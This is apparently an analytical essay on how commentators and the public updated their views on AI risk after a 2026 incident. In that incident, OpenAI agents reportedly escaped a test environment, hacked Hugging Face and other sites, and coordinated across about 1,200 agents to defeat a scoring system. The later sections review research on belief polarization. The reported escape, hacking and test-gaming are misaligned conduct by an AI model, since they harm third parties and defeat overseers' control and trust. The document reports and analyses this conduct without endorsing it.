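Others saw the breach as a failure of human judgment and ordinary security. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted in Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said very basic engineering practices would have prevented it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told *Scientific American* that the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what it was asked and cheated along the way.

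Toner and Khlaaf appear to contradict each other about whether anyone knew how to prevent the breach, but they may be talking about different things. Nobody knows how to train a model that will never try to escape its test environment, though engineers may know how to build one it can't escape. Someone who believes both still has to decide which matters more for the next, more capable model.

This second reading gained support in September, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an analysis that many later commentators cited. Townhall, a conservative site, summarizes the analysis as finding "chiefly a human failure". By Townhall's account, OpenAI's engineers recognized that a model was exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. OpenAI says its security staff blocked one route, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents' messages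 meant. The company has an interest in this version, since missing a warning is less damning than ignoring one. Investigators with access to staff records could find out which account is right, and several official inquiries are under way. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge those inquiries to examine management's decisions, because an inquiry into the model's behavior could help the company defend itself.

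The third reading is that the breach was good publicity. In its strongest version, OpenAI staged or invented the incident. That is hard to believe, since Hugging Face reported an attack before OpenAI came forward, and outside investigators read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that no advertising benefit would outweigh the harm of seeming unable to control one's own product.

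More careful critics accept that the breach happened but object to how OpenAI described it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, suggested in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that talk of AI "going rogue" may have been intended to blur people's sense of what AI can do. Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology was also an advertisement, because it presented a badly built test as proof of an astonishingly capable model just before the company was due to go public. She may be right about OpenAI's motives, but they aren't evidence of how capable the model was.

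The fourth reading concerns who should have access to AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, safety restrictions on the American models it used first blocked the malicious material, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Sherman concludes that banning Chinese models could leave American companies worse defended. Within days, the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open security tools.

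Many of these supporters had commercial reasons to like the argument. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, points out that the Chinese model only examined records of the attack afterwards and did not identify the culprit. Cointelegraph's *Hugging Face Hack Exposes The Open-Weight AI Cybersecurity Paradox* (2026) adds that the model's lack of restrictions made it useful to defenders but also makes it potentially dangerous. Accepting the case for open models does not commit someone to any particular view about loss of control.

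### Who moved

The table includes people whose views before the breach are at least partly on record. The early remarks by Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei come from Cointelegraph. The columnist, a retired software developer, wrote *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026) for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

| Person | Earlier position | Reading of the breach | Position afterwards |
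|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Said in 2015 that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies first | The first security incident he felt "viscerally" | Paused some training, and said the pace of AI development may need to be controlled |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Said around 2022 that companies shouldn't race to build much bigger models | Not stated in the letter he signed | Signed a letter asking for international work on ways to control the pace |
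| Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | Wanted an international ban on superintelligent AI | Proof of the threat | Repeated the call for a ban |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | Expected AI systems to do this sort of thing | Entirely predictable | As worried as before, but more hopeful about a slowdown |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Ran a company that benefits from open models | "Mind-blowing", and an argument for open models | Asked for more transparency and $100 million for defenses |
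| Atlanta columnist | Unpersuaded by doom scenarios, by his own account | Models got around restrictions he had taken for granted | Still unpersuaded, but disturbed |

Nobody in the table clearly shifted their views against the evidence. Altman and the columnist became more cautious, Amodei made a public commitment consistent with his earlier statements, and the others mostly kept their positions.

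Altman's case is hard to interpret because he had other reasons to sound cautious. By September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development, but a slowdown that binds every company would hurt each of them less than stopping alone. Altman also had investors, regulators and his own worried employees to consider. The training pause is better evidence than his words because it delayed the company's work. Alexander takes it as a sign that OpenAI was serious, though he says he will admit he was wrong if the pause had another cause. Even if the pause was sincere, OpenAI might have stopped only because it no longer trusted its security, without Altman thinking AI any more likely to cause a catastrophe.

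Amodei was one of more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies who signed the letter, including five of Anthropic's seven founders. The breach had not necessarily changed all of their minds. Some AI executives had already hinted that they would slow down if everyone else did, and the letter let people say so alongside their colleagues. As with Velez and Liu's participants, people's willingness to state a view publicly can change even when they still hold the same view.

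Alexander finds it hard to understand anyone who became more worried after an event he considered so predictable. He might not need to change his estimate of AI risk, but people who found the breach less predictable should change theirs. Suppose a worried woman had given a breach like this a 95 percent chance. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21 percent if the breach happens and 1 percent if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 20 percent. When the breach happens, her estimate rises to 21 percent. A skeptic had given the breach only a 10 percent chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent if it happens and 0.02 percent if it doesn't. His estimate rises from about 0.12 percent to 1 percent, roughly eight times as high. The woman's estimate barely changes because she already expected the breach, so the small change doesn't show that she is stubborn.

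Some worried people became more hopeful. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points after the employees' letter. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, concerned participants who expected a better policy response had also become less worried.

The clearest evidence of someone moving the other way comes from Alexander, who criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for taking some reassurance from how little harm the attack did. Alexander compares this to relaxing about a hurricane because its first cloud brings only light rain. The comparison depends on the auxiliary belief that AI will do more harm as it improves. Someone who, like Finn, expected dangerous AI to do enormous damage at the first opportunity would have better grounds for reassurance.

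### What the three views predict

| View | Worried people should become | Skeptics should become | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed evidence hardens opinion | More worried | More dismissive than before | Skeptics becoming more worried |
| Opposing sides move in parallel | Slightly more worried | Slightly more worried | The sides moving in opposite directions |
| Moving apart can be reasonable | More or less worried, depending on their background beliefs | More or less worried, depending on their background beliefs | Movements that background beliefs held beforehand can't explain |

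Continued skepticism isn't enough to confirm the hardening view. Higgins thinks commentators repeated industry advertising, and Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, objects to the alarm about rogue AI, but either may have been just as skeptical in June. Bode also calls the event "genuinely fascinating", at least as an example of software automation, which suggests that Bode found something new in it.

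Several people outside the worried camp granted that they had learned something from the breach. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* concedes that "doomers" have a point. AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, called the breach new evidence that capable agents will sometimes override their instructions to reach a goal. Klonick, who blames OpenAI's engineering, accepts that safety researchers can plausibly claim vindication. These concessions fit parallel updating slightly better than hardening, but there are only a few of them, and a published concession doesn't show how far the writer's beliefs moved.

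METR's report is the best example of both sides using the same evidence. Newton wrote in Platformer that alarmed messages spread within hours of its publication in late August. According to Townhall, the Bulletin used the same report to conclude that people were at fault. This looks like biased assimilation, with one side noticing 700 cooperating agents and the other noticing the disabled safeguards, but the two sides were partly answering different questions. Cotra asked what more capable agents might do, while the Bulletin asked who was responsible for what these agents had done. Bisgaard found the same split between facts and blame.

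Each side proposed remedies that matched what it blamed for the breach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's admission. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks the problem was a company that cut corners, whereas a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful. She would prefer outside audits of how companies contain their tests, liability for harm to third parties, security standards and mandatory incident reporting. The bill would also require incident reporting, so the two sides disagree less about policy than about what caused the breach.

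### Why public commentary exaggerates the division

People with strong views are more likely to write about an incident, and journalists are more likely to quote them. Suppose 1,000 people hear about a breach, and only the 30 most alarmed and the 30 most dismissive post about it. A reporter who reads those posts will see an evenly split public, whatever the other 940 think. Newton's column on "AI denialism" answers hostile replies on the social network Bluesky, which came only from people who chose to respond. The Atlanta columnist was shaken but not converted. His reaction may be more typical, though it makes a less exciting headline.

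Summaries of the debate add to this by presenting contrasting views. The Week's *Rogue AI* pairs a columnist who asks whether we have already lost control of AI with others who think we must simply learn to manage it. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the population is evenly split between these views.

Commentators also often disagreed because they were writing at different times.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned |
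|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI system of unknown origin had attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models had done it, apparently to find the answers to a test |
| August 26 | About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, mainly to defeat the scoring system, and OpenAI had missed early signs |
| September | OpenAI's agents had also attacked other sites |

Klonick wrote on July 29 that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". Cotra published her judgment after seeing how hundreds of agents had coordinated. They might still disagree if they read the same file on the same day, but their articles don't show whether they would. Similarly, the facts changed between the Washington Examiner's July article and Townhall's September one, so the difference between the two may not mean that conservatives had divided or changed their minds.

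The last problem is that almost nobody wrote down a prior. Toner and Alexander both said afterwards that people who knew the field had expected something like this. They are probably right, since researchers had warned about it for years, but a warning doesn't show how likely its author thought a breach was. Someone who put the chance of a breach in 2026 at 30 percent could have published the same warning as someone who put it at 90 percent, and both may now remember having expected it.

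### The missing polls

Polls could show how people other than the most vocal commentators read the breach, but no pollster appears to have asked the same questions about AI risk before and after July 2026 and published the answers by both political party and previous concern about AI. No one appears to have surveyed the same group of AI experts before and after the breach either.

Comparing two ordinary national polls would help only a little because, like the polls after nuclear accidents, they wouldn't show whose views had changed. Any change would also be hard to attribute to the breach, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems. Focus groups run by political consultants are even weaker evidence, because the organizers choose a few people, frame the incident for them and let them influence one another, often for a client who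 wants a particular message to work.

Politicians' actions give only a hint of how the parties differed. The Kill Switch Act had a sponsor from each party. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee under the Republican Josh Hawley, the Federal Trade Commission, and attorneys general in states including Democratic California and Republican Alabama and Montana. The parties had not taken opposite sides on whether OpenAI should be held accountable for the breach. Ordinary Republicans and Democrats might still have responded differently, and agreement about investigating one company doesn't imply agreement about a treaty.

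### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would have to start surveying people before the next incident. They could recruit several thousand participants, including extra members of each governance camp, and ask them every few months how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. They would ask separately whom participants blame when AI systems cause harm, which policies they support, and whether they hold likely auxiliary beliefs, such as that AI companies exaggerate danger. If a skeptic adopted that belief only after an incident, the researchers could see that it had not already been guiding his interpretation.

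Participants would also need to say how they expect to interpret different kinds of incident. The researchers might describe an agent that breaks into another company without being told to, and ask how likely this is within a year if AI is dangerous and how likely if it isn't. Bayes' rule would turn the two answers into the estimate each participant should hold after such an incident. Lilley and Wheaton found that people tend to stick to what they predicted they would think, so the researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants these questions. To prevent arguments, people outside the study who don't know the results could decide whether a real event matches the description.

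Suppose one participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and thinks the incident is 60 percent likely if AI is dangerous and 30 percent likely if it isn't. Another puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and thinks the incident is 20 percent likely if AI is dangerous and 30 percent likely if it isn't. If the incident happens, the three views imply different results. Only the figures in the second row follow from these answers, and the others are illustrations.

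| View | First participant, after | Second participant, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed evidence hardens opinion | 45% | 0.5% |
| Moving apart can be reasonable | 33% | 1.3% |
| Opposing sides move in parallel | 23% | 5% |

In the first two rows, the participants move apart, and a researcher who had recorded only their estimates would call both results polarization. With the stated likelihoods, the researcher can distinguish people who follow their earlier beliefs from people who go further than those beliefs justify. One person's answers would be too unreliable for this, so the researcher would have to average over hundreds of people.

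A comparison group is the hardest part to arrange, because news of a serious incident reaches almost everyone. Within a day or two of the incident, researchers could give a random half of the participants a careful account of it and the other half an unrelated article. This would measure the effect of the account, but not of the incident itself, which many in both halves would already know about. Researchers could also interview a different random part of the group each week. They could then use the answers from the week before the incident to estimate what the people interviewed the week after would have said without it.

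The study would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. Coppock found an average shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that size in one camp, researchers would need nearly 400 people who read the account and nearly 400 who didn't. To have the same chance of detecting a difference that size between two camps' responses, they would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, a total of more than 3,000. Using each person's earlier answers would reduce these numbers somewhat. Few camps have 1,600 committed members willing to fill in surveys, so the study would measure the public's response better than campaigners' responses.

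The researchers should question everyone again after investigators publish their findings, and once more a few months later. After the Hugging Face breach, the first follow-up would have come when people knew only that some models had cheated on a test, and the second when they knew that hundreds of agents had worked together. If the camps had moved apart in July and closer together in September, missing facts would have caused at least part of the early division.

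## What kinds of evidence narrow disagreement

The facts about the Hugging Face breach came out over two months, and the later ones may have narrowed disagreement among some readers. Researchers have tested whether people accept unwelcome evidence more readily when there is more of it, when it all supports the same conclusion, when it comes from an unexpected source, and when it addresses their own reasons for their views.

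Most of these experiments measure whether people change their minds, but evidence that moves both sides equally leaves them as far apart as before. Alarming evidence narrows the gap only if skeptics raise their risk estimates more than worried people do, and reassuring evidence narrows it only if worried people lower theirs more than skeptics do. An experiment that gives alarming evidence only to skeptics can show that they raised their estimates, but concluding that the evidence narrows the gap requires assuming that worried people would have raised theirs less.

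### How much unwelcome evidence it takes

Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, asked whether people who defend a favorite politician against bad news eventually stop. They recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa for a simulated presidential primary and analyzed data from 189. Each participant spent 25 minutes at a computer learning about four invented candidates from their own party by clicking on headlines that appeared and disappeared.

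After about seven minutes, the voters rated the candidates from 0 to 100. The computer then began giving each voter's favorite some positions that the voter opposed. Someone who supported abortion rights, for example, might learn that her favorite opposed them. The researchers randomly set the share of available information that was unwelcome at 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80 percent.

Voters in the 40 and 80 percent groups liked their favorite less by the end. Those in the 20 percent group hardly changed their ratings, and those in the other two groups rated their favorite slightly higher. Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve relating ratings to the share of unfavorable information each voter actually saw. Ratings rose until this share reached about 13 percent and then began to fall. They dropped below the rating of a candidate about whom the voter had seen no unfavorable information only when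 the share reached about 28 percent.

The evidence that a lot of unfavorable information erodes support is much stronger than the evidence that a little increases it. The three groups that received the least did not differ significantly from one another, so the early rise could be due to chance. The 13 percent figure also depends on the type of curve the researchers chose. That curve turns upward again somewhere past the halfway mark, even though voters who saw the most unfavorable information had less than a 20 percent chance of voting for their original favorite. The researchers think these voters had lost interest in him and were reading about his rivals.

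Redlawsk and colleagues suggest that voters at first defend a favorite by recalling his good points, and that growing anxiety eventually makes them judge him more carefully. Voters who had seen a little unfavorable information later remembered more good things about their favorite. Negative feelings, such as being upset or nervous, increased with the share of unfavorable information but were weaker among those who had seen the most. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove anxiety caused the change. People can also reach a tipping point just by following Bayes' rule, as Finn did after several mild incidents.

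The voters had known their favorites for only seven minutes, and the researchers expect strong partisans in a real campaign to need far more bad news, so the figures of 13 and 28 percent are not thresholds for the AI dispute. The researchers reported results only for favorites, not for candidates the voters disliked. A supporter who stops liking a candidate presumably ends up closer to people who never liked him, but the experiment did not measure this.

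If the share of unwelcome information also matters for beliefs about AI, which is an extrapolation, the same incident could affect two people very differently. An office worker who uses an AI assistant every day without trouble might see the Hugging Face breach as one bad item among hundreds of good ones. Someone who learns about AI mainly from accident reports would find almost everything unfavorable. Even one serious incident might then do little to change the office worker's mind, while a year in which her own assistant often misbehaved might do a lot.

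### Evidence that all points one way

The students in the 1979 experiment read one study on each side of the question. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin doubts that such mixed evidence should change anyone's mind. She says in *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (HWS News, 2025), published by the college where she teaches, that she might not change her own beliefs after reading two studies with opposite findings.

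*When the Shot Backfires* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which Anglin gave people one-sided rather than mixed evidence. Americans recruited online read invented research summaries that either all supported or all opposed their view on religion, gun control or whether the death penalty deters crime. Their beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Anglin told HWS News that she first checked whether she had miscoded her data. She and three former students later replicated the result with studies on capital punishment, gun control and video games, and in many cases the change lasted at least a day.

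These results show that people can accept unwelcome evidence when it is consistent. Whether opposing sides would end up closer also depends on how much people's views shift when the same summaries support what they already believe.

Seetahul and Greitemeyer suspected that Anglin's participants had too little at stake, so they chose the claim that violent video games make people aggressive, which frequent players might take as an accusation. In two experiments with 788 people each, participants reported how many days a week they played each of three kinds of game that usually involve violence, and these were added up to give a score from 0 to 21.

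In the first experiment, some participants read the abstracts of two real papers that found that violent games increase aggression, and others read the abstracts of two that found no effect. Before and after reading, participants estimated how aggressive a typical player would be after playing games of varying violence for varying lengths of time. The researchers used these estimates instead of asking directly about beliefs, to make the purpose less obvious. Participants whose estimates rose with the amount of violence evidently believed that violence in games increases aggression.

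People who seldom played moved towards the conclusion that violent games increase aggression. Those with scores from 7 to 15 did not detectably move, and those with scores of 16 or more moved away from that conclusion. The second experiment used invented papers with identical methods, along with a press article about them. People with scores of 9 or more again moved away from the claim that games cause aggression, but those who seldom played did not detectably move towards it.

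The table shows how strongly people's playing habits predicted their beliefs in the second experiment. Zero would mean that frequent and infrequent players held the same belief on average. A negative number means that frequent players were less inclined to think violent games cause aggression.

| What people read | Link between playing and belief, before | Link between playing and belief, after |
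|---|---|---|
| Violent games increase aggression | −0.18 | −0.45 |
| Violent games have no effect | −0.21 | −0.04 |

Consistent evidence of harm more than doubled the difference between frequent and infrequent players, and consistent evidence of no harm almost removed it. Infrequent players, who had little at stake, accepted the reassuring papers and came down to roughly where the frequent players were. Frequent players had a lot at stake and did not accept the alarming papers. One-sided evidence therefore narrowed the gap only when the people who had to change their views had little at stake.

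The belief measure was unreliable for individuals, since scores before and after the reading were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.11). The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy. Frequent players who read that games have no effect did not detectably change their beliefs, so the alarming papers seem to have caused the other frequent players to move away from the papers' conclusions. Seetahul and Greitemeyer acknowledge that frequent players may reasonably trust years of their own experience over a few abstracts. That would explain a lack of change better than it explains a move in the opposite direction.

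People who build AI systems may resemble the frequent players. They work with the technology every day, and a claim that it is dangerous reflects badly on their work. If the comparison holds, clear evidence of danger would persuade the uninvolved public but widen its disagreement with the industry. Treaty advocates who have built careers on the danger might resist clear evidence of safety in the same way.

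After Soares's talk at Harvard, newcomers to the arguments became more worried about AI risk and self-described experts became slightly less worried. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the talk may have opened a gap between them, but there were too few experts to be sure.

Mixed evidence may also preserve disagreement by persuading people that research can't answer the question. Rosman, Kerwer and colleagues (2021), in *Person- and Situation-Specific Factors in Discounting Science via Scientific Impotence Excuses*, asked 901 Germans to read eight invented study summaries comparing acupuncture with massage as a treatment for back pain. Some read only summaries that favored acupuncture, others read only summaries that favored massage, and the rest read four of each. Half the participants believed in acupuncture and half had no opinion.

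Participants who read the mixture claimed more strongly that science cannot settle the matter. Believers in acupuncture also made this claim more strongly when the studies favored massage. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's belief in acupuncture changed. Still, someone who decides that research cannot answer a question has little reason to change their mind when the next study appears. After an ambiguous AI incident, both camps could agree that nobody can know what it means and keep their existing views.

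A thorough investigation can remove only some of the ambiguity. OpenAI's staff records might settle who was to blame for the Hugging Face breach, but readers could still disagree about how the next, more capable model will behave.

### Statements against the speaker's interest

When someone says something that harms her own side, listeners have less reason to suspect her motives. Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein have argued that such a speaker can persuade an audience that would dismiss the same statement from an opponent. A warning about AI should then be especially convincing when it comes from a company that sells AI, but only if listeners agree about what the company stands to lose.

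Suppose a company warns that its new model is dangerous. Iris thinks warnings drive away customers and invite regulation, so a company would seldom issue one without good reason. Jack thinks warnings advertise how powerful a model is, so a company might well issue one without good reason.

| | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate of danger, before and after |
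|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 60% | 10% | 6 | 20% → 60% |
| Jack | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 20% → 23% |

Iris and Jack agreed before the warning, which left them 37 points apart. Both became more worried, so they have not polarized. Klonick read OpenAI's apology for the breach much as Jack would.

A company could make its warning more convincing to Jack by delaying a profitable release. That would be an expensive way to advertise, so he should think a company less likely to do it if the model were safe. If he halved that probability, the second figure in his row, to 25 percent, his ratio would be 2.4 and his estimate would rise to about 38 percent. A survey like the one proposed for the next incident could measure how many people reason like Jack.

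*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports a more direct test of how people respond to a source that concedes a point. In its second study, people judged how much they would believe a research finding after other researchers had published evidence against it.

| | Original researchers did not acknowledge the contrary evidence | Original researchers acknowledged it |
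|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence appeared in a different journal | 58.6 | 20.8 |
| Contrary evidence appeared in the same journal | 41.3 | 13.9 |

The figures are average levels of belief in the original finding. An admission of error by the original researchers lowered belief more than publication in the same journal did. But each participant judged every situation, which made the differences between the situations obvious. The original researchers also know their finding better than anyone else, so participants may have been responding to the researchers' expertise as well as their admission. Because the participants did not belong to opposing camps, the result shows that belief changed but not that disagreement narrowed.

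A statement from an unexpected source could narrow disagreement because it is news mainly to one side. If a well-known skeptic about AI risk said that an incident had alarmed him, treaty advocates would already agree, but other skeptics would have a reason to reconsider. The 2023 adversarial collaboration supports this indirectly. Its skeptics expected superforecasters, but not alignment researchers, to sway them, though they were only predicting their own behavior.

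Evidence from party politics suggests that the source of a message may not matter much. In a 2023 study that Velez and Liu cite, messages persuaded people almost as well when their party's leader disagreed with the message.

### Answering a person's own reasons

A general report on an incident may not address a particular reader's reason for her view. Someone who thinks that people could always switch a dangerous system off will learn little from an account of how well it can hack. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried answering people individually, by having people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that gave them evidence about that theory. The participants' belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted.

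An AI might persuade people because it seems impartial, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing than admitting one to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Their 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against the belief in a short conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert".

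Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. The label made no detectable difference, and neither did making the model's conversational style more human. Of the participants who were told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later wrote something showing they thought it was a person, and 21 percent suspected an AI.

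The study is better evidence about the label than about how much counterarguments reduce confidence. Every participant heard counterarguments, so no comparison group shows what would have happened without them. The researchers also kept only people who were at least 50 percent confident at the start, and some of them would probably have reported lower confidence the second time even without hearing counterarguments.

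These conversations brought believers closer to expert opinion because the researchers chose beliefs that experts reject and told the model to argue against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) point out in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that language models can also promote conspiracy theories. A model that gave treaty advocates the best arguments for a treaty and opponents the best arguments against one could increase their disagreement.

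There is no similar expert consensus on the risk of an AI catastrophe, so someone designing such a conversation would have to decide what the model should argue for. They could avoid that choice by having it argue against each person's view, since civil arguments softened people's views in Velez and Liu's third experiment. If both sides of a dispute softened equally, they would move towards each other. This would be straightforward to test with treaty advocates and their opponents, but the studies described here dealt with other subjects.

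Tailored arguments are less persuasive when people think the source is on the other side. In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT. Each person held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

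Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with accurate information linking Sam Altman to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Warning that the training data favored the other party | 0.93 |
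| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28 percent, with a margin of error from 16 to 40 percent. The share of people who completely gave up the mistaken view fell from 34 to 22 percent. A general warning that AI can be biased, with no mention of either party, had no detectable effect.

This fits the finding that it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an expert or an AI. People seem not to mind much if an argument comes from a machine, even one that makes mistakes, but they resist a source they think favors their opponents. Those who had read the stronger warning wrote and argued more in the conversation, much as Edwards and Smith's students raised more objections to unwelcome conclusions. Even so, almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

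The warnings reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, but in public life they may reach only one side. Suppose two groups hold the same mistaken view equally strongly, and only one has heard that the chatbot favors its opponents. If they responded like the participants in this experiment, the unwarned group would move 1.20 points and the warned group 0.86. The conversations would make both groups more accurate but open a gap of about a third of a point between them.

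A chatbot that explains AI risk would face a similar problem. It usually comes from a company with a stake in the answer, and each camp could suspect that company of slanting the answer towards the other camp's view. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings about party politics, so their 28 percent figure may not apply to suspicions about commercial interests. If those suspicions have a similar effect, the chatbot's arguments would persuade both camps less than they should.

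## What procedures narrow disagreement

People can change how they handle evidence about an incident even when it stays ambiguous. Researchers have tried asking them to imagine the opposite result, reminding them of their strengths, paying them for accuracy, having them make forecasts, and having them meet with opponents. As Ana and Ben showed, people can judge evidence with less bias and still be no closer in their beliefs, so researchers have to check each procedure for both effects.

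### Imagining the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reused the 1979 capital punishment materials with new instructions. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more. Students asked to be fair were about as one-sided as the 1979 students, who had received no such instruction.

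A request for fairness probably fails because people think they are already being fair. A student who objects that a study compared only ten pairs of states has found a real weakness, but she doesn't notice that she wouldn't have objected if the study had supported her view. The second instruction makes her ask herself whether she would have. Edwards and Smith, and Taber and Lodge, also told people to judge arguments objectively, with little success.

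The fairness instruction also made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see. If students had only been trying to please the researchers, it should have worked at least as well as the other instruction.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments in 1984, with 150 people in all. In both, considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, and materials that drew attention to the opposite possibility also helped.

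Someone reading METR's report on the Hugging Face breach could use the same check. A skeptic who complains that three outsiders spent only six days at OpenAI can ask whether he would have called six days too short if they had found nothing alarming. A treaty advocate who praises the investigators' independence can ask whether she would still have praised it in that case.

The procedure may sometimes overcorrect. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce bias, describes two possible reasons it works: people who think of an alternative may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. A middle answer is sensible when the evidence is evenly mixed, as it was in the capital punishment experiment, but it would be a mistake if an incident were strong evidence of danger. Gita and Hugo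 also had good reason to trust a surprising study less, and someone who forced herself to rate both studies equally would ignore that reason.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) found that telling people to consider the opposite had small effects on a different bias, anchoring, in which a first number or impression pulls later judgments towards it. Participants who had started from a high rating of a supplier put the chance of using it again at 73.5 percent. Those also told to consider the opposite put it at 68.2 percent, but they rated the supplier's service no differently. The study did not repeat the 1984 experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether that result would hold up today.

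### Reminding people of their other strengths

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, started from the idea that a strong belief can be part of what makes a person think well of herself, so evidence against the belief also threatens her self-image. Accepting the evidence is less threatening if she has just been reminded that she is a good friend or a funny person. Psychologists call such a reminder self-affirmation.

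In the first of three studies, some students wrote about a personal quality they valued, such as their sense of humor, while others listed everything they had eaten in the past 48 hours. All then read an invented report that contradicted their view of the death penalty. In the second study, the experimenter falsely told some students that they had scored in the top 5 percent on a test of reading other people. In the third, students read a debate on abortion with persuasive arguments on both sides, then wrote about a quality they valued.

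| Students | Measure | Affirmed | Not affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72, death penalty | Movement towards the report, 13-point scale | 1.74 | 1.56 (no detectable difference) |
| 80, death penalty | Movement towards the report, 7-point scale | 1.93 | 1.25 |
| 64, abortion | How much higher they rated their own side's advocate, 9-point scale | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 64, abortion | Reported effect of the debate on their confidence (5 means none) | 5.53 | 6.35 |

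Affirmed students in the first study responded more favorably to the report overall, although they kept their view of the death penalty. In the second study, 62 percent of affirmed students moved at least two points towards the report, compared with 40 percent of the others. But an experimenter had just praised the affirmed students in person, so some may have wanted to be agreeable.

The abortion study is the closest parallel to an ambiguous AI incident. Affirmation reduced the bias mainly by lowering students' ratings of their own side's advocate, and it had no reliable effect on their ratings of the opponent. Both groups still said the debate had made them more confident, though the affirmed students reported a smaller increase. This result relies on students' reports of their own change, the same measure that misled researchers in the original capital punishment experiment.

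Later work on politics has been discouraging. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, published a series of studies in which separate research teams tested how various kinds of affirmation affected policy attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories and feelings about the other party. The teams consistently found little effect. Their results suggest that affirmation is unlikely to do much to narrow a dispute about AI governance, though they don't prove that the 2000 results were wrong, because the studies did not exactly repeat those experiments.

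### Paying for accurate answers

Surveys often find that Republicans and Democrats disagree about simple facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In 2015, John Bullock and colleagues tested whether people believed their answers or gave them to support their party. They offered small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

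Paying people for answering "don't know" discourages bluffing. Suppose a correct answer earns a dollar and "don't know" earns 40 cents. Someone who wants the money should answer only if she thinks she is more than 40 percent likely to be right. If she takes the 40 cents, she had no firm belief about the fact, and her unpaid answer would have shown only which party she liked.

The same year, Markus Prior and colleagues reported similar results for questions about the economy, where both payment and a simple request to answer accurately reduced the partisan gap. The request for accuracy worked where Lord and colleagues' request for fairness had not. This may be because people were recalling facts and only had to stop themselves from giving the answer that favored their party, whereas someone judging a study has no accurate answer to recall.

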